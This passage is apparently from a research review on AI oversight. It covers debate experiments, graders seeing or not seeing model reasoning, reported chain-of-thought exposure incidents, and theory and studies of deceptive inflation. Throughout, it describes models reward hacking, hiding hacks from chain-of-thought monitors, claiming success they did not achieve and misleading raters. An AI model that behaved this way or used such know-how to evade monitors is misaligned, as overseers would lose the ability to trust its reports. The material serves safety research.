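| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
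| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarize its opinion instead of checking it. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and with only five pairings it is hard to know which of these differences mattered, so Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

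Where debate worked, it helped mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 points. This is valuable for training because a policy learns from every bad answer that earns a reward.

In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent critique therefore provided nearly all of the benefit using fewer resources.

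### Training a policy with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model provides the reward. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, and used those answers to measure the judge's mistakes but not in training.

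One policy learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. The reward continued to rise, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the policy's accuracy fell. Training with a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and prevented the drop in accuracy.

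The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which mattered more because developers without known answers would have had no reliable way to tell when to stop training.

When critiques had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this problem but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error.

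A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' result. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. But Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges did not benefit from rebuttals, so it is not yet clear when a second round is worthwhile.

### People and AI models as judges

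In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used no hidden source. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The study collected 507 decisions from people across five conditions. About half of the participants in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

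People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but this group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Combining the votes of several judges who had read the same debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%.

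Among AI judges given no prior belief, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 78.9% was not significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when their instructions included a correct or mistaken general belief.

The paper's title is therefore a little too broad. The stronger AI judges already knew much of the material and remained far more accurate than people, even when debate didn't help them. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and AI judges. What the judges already knew may explain much of the difference between these results, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

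A judge who depends on debaters for the facts can also be swayed by how they present them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one debate each and identify the culprit in a detective story they had not read. The researchers made 64 altered versions of four debates. In each version, they rewrote one side's later turns to add logical fallacies, professional jargon, extra length or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind.

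The altered style shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Either side could use these styles, so the result does not mean that debate made judges 8.6 points less accurate.

The experiment was designed to find a vulnerability, and it may overstate how often one would matter. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. A live opponent might have reduced the effect or used the same tricks.

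### When an opponent can make up for a hidden source

Hiding the source from the judge is tolerable when an opponent has access to the source, can prove what it contains, and gains by revealing what the policy left out.

Showing raters two answers side by side, as GopherCite did, doesn't provide that motive, because neither answer is written to expose flaws in the other. When Kenton and colleagues let their judge compare two solutions to the same mathematics problem, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution.

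In the earlier example of 100 answers, raters judged 80 correctly and approved 20 with contradicted quotes. Suppose an opponent reads the document and can add one verified quote to each answer. If it finds 15 of the contradictions, but its objections also lead raters to reject 5 of the 60 sound answers, the number of correct verdicts rises to 90. Developers would have to measure both effects, because an opponent rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to object to good answers too.

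The reward model should then also receive the opponent's quote, because the quote influenced the labels. Irving and colleagues planned for a model that would predict people's verdicts on debates, and suggested testing it by showing the same debate to the model and to people. Including the quote keeps the reward model's view matched to the raters' while adding some of the evidence that the policy left out.

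This protection fails if the opponent can read only what the policy passes on. If a search agent left a contradicting page unopened, an opponent that receives only the opened pages will not see that page either, so it needs to be able to run its own searches.

Debate also fails if the judge can't verify the evidence. With the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the critic routinely invented quotes from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. A judge without the source would be even easier to mislead. Software can verify quotes, but not paraphrases or claims about the document as a whole. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

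Finally, an opponent can overlook the same problems as the policy. In most of these experiments, the debaters were copies of the same model, which are likely to share blind spots. If neither copy realizes that a footnote undermines the answer, neither will quote it, and the judge may take the opponent's silence as a sign that the answer is sound.

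## Whether the grader should see the policy's reasoning

Most current policies write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. OpenAI and Google try to keep it out of the reward, and when Anthropic's graders received it during training, the company reported this as an error. Showing it to the grader still seems like an easy way to give the grader more information, because it may contain what a debating opponent would overlook, such as a doubt about a source or a plan to cheat on a test.

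### Why developers withhold it

The argument for showing a reward model only what raters see applies to the policy's reasoning as well as to documents. Raters usually don't read the reasoning, which can be many times longer than the answer, so a reward model doesn't need it to predict their choices. That would change if raters began to read the reasoning. The argument also doesn't apply to a grader that works from a rubric.

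Developers also want to stop the policy from persuading its grader. The reasoning may include unsupported claims, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed". Such claims swayed the graders in *OSReward*, and the search method ECA hid them from its scorer. This risk is a reason to hide or discount whatever the grader can't check, including unsupported claims in the final answer. A grader that can compare the claims with a log of tool results is harder to persuade.

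Monitoring is now the most discussed reason to hide the policy's reasoning from the grader. Developers read the reasoning, or have other models read it, to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If those signs lower the reward, the policy can raise its score by leaving them out, without behaving any better. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that developers should train on the output and never on the signals they use to detect misbehavior.

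The need to monitor the policy's reasoning is a reason to withhold it even from a perfectly accurate grader. A separate monitor can still read everything, as long as its verdicts do not affect the reward. This concern applies mainly to training. With best-of-n, the policy doesn't learn to write differently, although the grader may still favor answers whose reasoning happens to omit something.

### What OpenAI's reward model received

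OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, to follow its safety policies. The method teaches a model the text of the policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It starts with a model that has had no safety training and proceeds as follows:

1. Developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning and an answer.
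2. A reward model that has access to the policy filters these examples.
3. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new responses, again with access to the policy.

The reward model could read the reasoning when it filtered examples. During reinforcement learning, it received only the prompt and the final response, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot says this is because penalizing "bad thoughts" can lead a model to hide them and still take the undesirable action.

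That is the monitoring argument. OpenAI can't have been trying to match the raters' view, because it emphasizes that the method needs no human labels for the reasoning or the answers. Its reward model is closer to a prompted grader than to GopherCite's reward model, though both reward models had a restricted view.

Training also affected the reasoning despite the restriction, because fine-tuning in step 3 trains the model to imitate reasoning that passed a filter. In a comment on a later review of OpenAI's training, one reader suggested that fine-tuning on reasoning of any origin might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but was unsure how much this matters in practice. Imitation is at least a different kind of pressure from reinforcement learning, because the model copies fixed examples instead of searching for whatever wording scores best.

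### OpenAI finds reasoning in its graders' input

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had received the policy's reasoning during reinforcement learning for several released models. It found these cases by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically. Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

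OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on how well people could monitor the models. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Giving the graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores.
- A monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, who built a set of tests for how much a monitor can learn about a model's behavior from its reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
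- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and various amounts of training were not enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused.

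The remaining concern is effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. OpenAI found that showing a grader the reasoning changed its verdicts about as often as slightly rewording its prompt without showing the reasoning. If rewording a prompt changes 3% of verdicts, for example, a further 1% changed by the reasoning would be hard to notice.

One percent of 1.5% sounds negligible, but training runs at this scale are enormous. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. The effective amount of training on the reasoning could then be as high as

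0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

The reviewer thinks this pressure could plausibly exceed the pressure applied in almost all published research on how quickly such training makes reasoning less informative. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional, so a grader influenced by the reasoning 1% of the time has 1% of the effect of one influenced every time. That holds for the simplest training algorithms with small steps. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it for real systems, but adds that the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

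The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, the policy mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those, which amount to 15 in every million trajectories. (The review's figure, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, is ten times too high.) The policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

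The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to take a harmful action. The more serious harm would be the loss of early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem. OpenAI's pressure experiments don't settle the matter, because they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training may change rare admissions at a different speed.

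How convincing the case is also depends a lot on how far readers trust OpenAI. It added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it treats the amount of computation used in its training as a commercial secret. The reviewer found the case "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting only favorable evidence.

### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reported a similar error. The error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced it to three types of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

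The 8% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.5%, because showing the grader the reasoning does harm only to the extent that the reasoning changes the score. If a program checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the policy's reasoning doesn't affect the score. Tasks with a verifiable result may therefore have put little or no pressure on the reasoning. But a language model that grades such a task may well deduct points when it reads that the policy intends to cheat, and its rubric may include general rules of good conduct. An experiment like OpenAI's, which compared graders with and without the reasoning, would show how often this happened.

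Anthropic's argument that Mythos posed acceptable risk did not depend much on being able to monitor its reasoning, so the error does limited damage to that argument. But it still gives outsiders less reason to take the reasoning at face value when they look for signs of bad intentions.

Critics were more troubled that the error went unnoticed through the training of three models, even though Anthropic had already found another fault that exposed the reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

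A simple check, reading the exact grader input for 100 episodes drawn at random from all the tasks, would probably have caught it. The chance of missing an error that affects 8% of episodes would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller fault would have been much harder to find this way. If it affected 1 episode in 10,000, a sample of 100 would have had about a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

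Redwood Research doubts that either company's exposure did much harm to its models, and it praises both companies for reporting it. But it quotes and agrees with an earlier criticism of Anthropic, that nobody can rely on a developer's safety assessments if the developer can't be confident that training is going to plan. The critics expect such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI, because today's models mainly try to do well on whatever someone might check. OpenAI's detection system may reliably prevent this mistake, but Redwood worries that companies will make similar ones elsewhere and discover them only after several models are in use.

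### Google's run and its comparison

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning, with a large effect. Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. No production model came out of the run.

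Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, so anyone who tracked only those words would have wrongly thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

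To estimate roughly what this meant for a monitor, suppose the model made 100 hacks in a batch of tasks at the start, and that hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. The drop in wording was larger, at 61%, perhaps because the model wrote less about each hack. So even after this training, someone who read the reasoning closely could still see most hacks.

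Mentions of hacking could also have dropped because the reasoning became shorter as training continued, or because the model learned a hack so well that it no longer needed to think about it. Google therefore looked at a comparable run from after it had removed the reasoning from the grader's view. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop in the first one. However, this compares only two runs, and because it concerns the wording of the reasoning, it doesn't by itself show that the penalty made the model hack more often.

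Google's result is compatible with OpenAI's. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which the model was writing about in its reasoning, so the score depended heavily on that reasoning. At OpenAI, the reasoning apparently had little effect on the graders' scores, and only a small share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training used the affected grader.

OpenAI's reassuring experiments may not apply to other companies' models, because a model with more control over its reasoning may need less training to leave something out. Cheng reports that Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's on the CoTControl benchmark, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model in October 2026.

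### Penalizing only the output

Training still affects the policy's reasoning when the developer hides it from the grader. When a response earns a high reward, reinforcement learning makes the entire response more likely, including the reasoning that led to it.

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalizing only the output could also change the reasoning. They call this feedback spillover and suggest two ways it could happen. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one may carry over to the other. Second, the output depends on the reasoning. A model that has just written about cheating is more likely to mention it in its answer and lose reward, so training favors reasoning that doesn't mention cheating.

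The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles. The model earned a point for a correct answer and lost points for a particular feature of its output. In the simplest experiment, it had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and each use of the word "detector" in the output lowered its score by a fixed amount, up to a limit. The penalty never applied to the reasoning, but the word became much rarer there too, and in one run it disappeared.

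In another experiment, the model could run commands in a terminal and had to submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had changed the expected answer so that no honest solution could pass. The model could pass only by reading the expected answer in the program's code, where it was stored under the name "ground truth", or by changing the code. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the model's reasoning, but the model kept reading the answer and passing as often as before.

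A missing word is weak evidence of concealment. Tomek Korbak pointed out in a comment that training may have made one word less likely everywhere, which would not work for anything more complicated. The researchers' last experiment gives stronger evidence because it penalized a topic rather than a word. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model was talking about reading the checking program. It saw the model's explanations of what it was doing, but not its reasoning or commands. The model began to discuss reading the program less in both its output and its reasoning. In most attempts, it also wrote things like "Since I can't see the code" in the same turn that it opened the file.

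Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, praised the research but listed several caveats:

- The cheat takes little or no reasoning, so the model loses nothing by not writing about it.
- With a single task, the model can learn tricks specific to that task.
- The researchers designed the reward to cause concealment, even removing the commands from the judge's view.
- Cheating was the only way to pass.
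- The judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the pass rate also fell by 11 percentage points. This could mean that rewards of this kind make a model less capable, or that they do reduce bad behavior.

Lukemarks accepted the caveats but reported a run of 40,000 episodes, four times as long as the earlier ones. The penalty score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average for the shorter runs, so the loss of performance may have been temporary. Lukemarks also said the effect had been easy to produce and the penalized words were the first ones the researchers had tried.

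One remedy, proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. Each learns separately, so a habit of careful wording in the output can't spread to the reasoning through shared weights. In the terminal experiment, this increased the use of the penalized phrase in the reasoning in 5 of 10 runs. But the output still follows from the reasoning, so the remedy addresses only one of the two suggested causes.

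Later evidence is mixed. Google's comparison run is mildly reassuring, since mentions of hacking held steady when the grader couldn't see the reasoning. If that run still penalized shortcuts in the output, spillover there was small. But Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models each do more damage to the monitoring of OpenAI's models than the accidental exposure did. It warns outsiders and company staff against focusing too much on keeping the reasoning away from graders.

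### Bad methods behind good answers

The drawback of withholding the reasoning is that the grader can't penalize a bad method that produces a good-looking answer. Suppose 100 solutions to programming tasks all look correct, but 20 work only on the tests. In 15 of those 20 cases, the policy's reasoning shows this, but a grader that sees only the solutions can't penalize them.

A grader that sees only the solutions rewards all 20 cheats, while one that also reads the reasoning rejects 15 and rewards 5. Reading the reasoning is clearly better for filtering solutions once. But in training, it means that cheating is rewarded only when the reasoning doesn't reveal it, and as that kind of cheating becomes more common, both the grader and any separate monitor lose their best evidence. Training with the solutions-only grader does nothing to discourage cheating, but the monitor can still find about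 three-quarters of it.

Some researchers think the reasoning should count anyway. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning and safe answers together. It warns that training on outcomes alone can produce safe answers for the wrong reasons. The mismatch between reasoning and answer grows under prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's response. The paper acknowledges that optimization pressure can make reasoning obfuscated. Rewarding consistency does not remove that risk, because a policy can make its reasoning and answer agree by leaving the real motive out of both. *Truthful or Fabricated?*, a 2025 paper on misleading explanations, instead gives the reward model separate evidence of what influenced the answer.

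Developers can often avoid the dilemma by showing the grader the policy's actions and hiding only its reasoning. In the terminal experiment by lukemarks and colleagues, the judge could not see the command that opened the checking program. If it had seen that command, it would not have needed the reasoning to recognize the cheat. Similarly, if a coding agent edits its own tests, the grader can see the edit in the log. A policy can still change its actions to look better, but hiding an action is usually harder than omitting a sentence from its reasoning.

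Some bad methods are visible only in the model's reasoning. A model that screens job applications might reject a qualified candidate because of age but cite a lack of experience. The grader would see a plausible rejection and an acceptable explanation. If a monitor finds the real reason in the chain of thought, the developer can test the model on applications that differ only in age and reward equal treatment. This trains the model's decisions rather than how it explains them.

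## How a policy exploits what the evaluator cannot see

A policy can exploit a restricted view without planning to. If hiding a failure earns a better score than admitting it, training makes hiding more common. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically when this happens. Language models behave in similar ways, but it's often hard to tell whether a restricted view is the cause.

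### What training maximizes

Let s be everything that happens in one run of a task, and let G(s) be its true value to the rater. The rater sees only O(s), where O is the observation function. For an agent working in a terminal, s includes every command and its result, and O(s) might be just the log file.

Different runs can leave the same log, so the rater has to guess what happened. B(s′ | o) is the rater's belief, meaning the probability the rater gives to run s′ after seeing o. The rater judges the log by the average value of the runs that could have produced it, weighted by this belief:

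G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

G measures how good a run is, and G_obs measures how good a rater expects it to be from what they can see. Suppose a rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 70% chance of a success worth 10 points and a 30% chance of a hidden failure worth −10. Every run with that log, including the failures, then has G_obs = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

When raters compare two runs, they prefer s to s′ with probability σ( β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)) ), where β reflects how consistent they are. Standard RLHF assumes that the raters saw everything and fits a score whose differences explain their choices. With unlimited comparisons, the only score that explains them is G_obs plus a constant.

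This is true even if the reward model reads the complete run, because the labels still depend only on the log. Lang and Forré also describe this case. Training then pushes the policy to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, but the developer wanted it to maximize J, the average of G.

The two averages would be equal if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that 30% of clean logs conceal a failure would discount every clean log by the right amount, and the errors on individual runs would cancel out. But training changes the policy. If it learns to conceal more failures while raters still assume 30%, they will rate its clean logs too highly.

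### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure raters' mistakes in both directions. The overestimation error of a run is G_obs − G if the run looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the run looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs.

They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible one:

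- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The policy looks better, and raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: E⁻ and J are both lower. Raters underestimate the policy less, but it achieves less.

For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Deceptive inflation occurs whenever the evaluator's false beliefs become more common because they raise the score, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

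The paper's Theorem 4.5 applies when a given run always produces the same observation. Under the theorem, if a policy π* is best by J but not by J_obs, and a policy π_obs is best by J_obs but not by J, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

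E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation because J_obs has also risen, and a fall in E⁻ is overjustification because J has also fallen.

The theorem doesn't quantify how much value is lost. It describes the policy that looks best to raters, which real training may never reach. It also assumes idealized raters who have enough time and assign probabilities to complete runs. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

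Raters can't always fix the problem by choosing differently. In one of the paper's examples, a policy can take action a, b or c, and no pattern of preferences leads it to c, the best action. Action c usually looks the same as b to the rater, but it occasionally leads to outcome a instead. If raters favor a, the policy learns to take a. If they favor the appearance shared by b and c, it learns to take b, because b produces that appearance every time.

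### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a driver for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then install CUDA, software for running computations on the chip. The agent gets 1 point for the driver and another 10 if CUDA installs successfully, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages. If it does this and the installation fails, it loses r more points, because the rater dislikes concealment.

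The rater sees only the log. A successful installation appears there whether or not the agent hides failures. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped after installing it, or may have hidden a later failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and r is 1:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
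|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Logging errors is the best choice, but at 50% suspicion, hiding them looks better. The hiding policy has an overestimation error of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points, compared with zero for the honest one, so it exhibits deceptive inflation.

The switch depends on how a failure looks. If the agent logs it, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent hides it, the run looks as if it is worth 1 − suspicion × (5 + r). Hiding therefore pays when

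suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure still gives it a higher score than if it had admitted the failure, deducting 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points instead of 5. A stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, to 50% when r = 5. If r = 0, hiding a failure scores higher than admitting it unless the rater is certain.

The researchers checked this by training a reward model on a simulated rater's choices and finding the best policy for it. The policy switched exactly where the formula predicted.

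Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping is worth 1 point, and an attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90% suspicion values stopping at −4.4, because the rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent learns to attempt the installation with full logging, mostly to prove that it isn't hiding anything, a behavior called overjustification.

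### The log that was too long

Another example shows that there may be no right level of suspicion. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace. With a "verbose" option, the log shows that the installation succeeded but fills with text the rater doesn't want.

A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 points, or 4 with the verbose log, and a failure costs 1. The chance of success is again 50%. If the log shows only Python, the rater has to decide how likely it is that NumPy was installed quietly. The values below leave out what Python itself is worth:

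| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the rater is trusting, the agent skips installing NumPy and still gets most of the credit for installing it. It switches to producing the long log that nobody wants when the rater's trust falls below 30%.

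The agent never learns to use the default log, although that is the best choice. Stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure, so it always looks better. The simulations matched the predicted switch except at four settings, where the agent was predicted to skip NumPy but used verbose logging.

Telling raters to be more skeptical would help in the CUDA example when the installation is worth attempting. In the NumPy example, it would only replace one bad habit with another, but training that accounts for the rater's blind spots can find the best policy.

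### Reports of actions that nobody saw

In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater's view depends only on what happened. They deliberately leave out agents that describe their own results, such as one that assures its client that investments are growing when they aren't. Language model agents routinely describe their own results. An evaluator who reads only the final message has to give a false report the same score as a true one with the same wording.

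Even a simple report from an agent can be wrong in several ways. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The agent may not have checked the email, the search may not have returned three messages, or the messages may be about something else. The user can't directly see which tools the agent used. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for cases where agents claim to have completed steps they did not carry out.

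*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking travel. The agent clicked a button and waited, but did not take the snapshot it needed to read the page. It then said it could see the reservation details and created two calendar events with the status "confirmed". Its final answer made the run look successful. Another agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. A language model judge that checked the tool calls caught this, and could generally identify false claims of success.

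In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases while the researchers made their tools fail in different ways. Across 2,100 runs, individual agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, typically because the agent had accepted faulty data as valid and built its answer on it.

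*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that the tool had failed. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly, so those that fabricated may not have known that anything was wrong. Much of the fabrication therefore occurred because the policy's own input lacked information, which is a different problem from the evaluator alone lacking it.

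These studies tested finished agents, so they don't show that the agents learned to make false reports because their evaluators had a limited view during training. To test that, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with an evaluator that sees the tool log and one with an evaluator that sees only the final message, and compare how often each makes false reports. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' theory to such agents, on the grounds that people may lack the time and capacity to assess a full run.

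### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. It is the best-known experiment with human raters, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it used small models that are several generations old.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about texts from QuALITY, the reading dataset used in the debate experiments. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems.

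People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to consider a question, the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
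|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

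The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, and the evaluator more easily caught that it was wrong.

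As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused much of the problem.

### What the reward model was missing

A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, makes the reading results look weaker. They found that neither reward model received the passage during training. The policy received only a short piece of it, cut off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The human evaluators had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it.

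A policy in this position can do little except guess and sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

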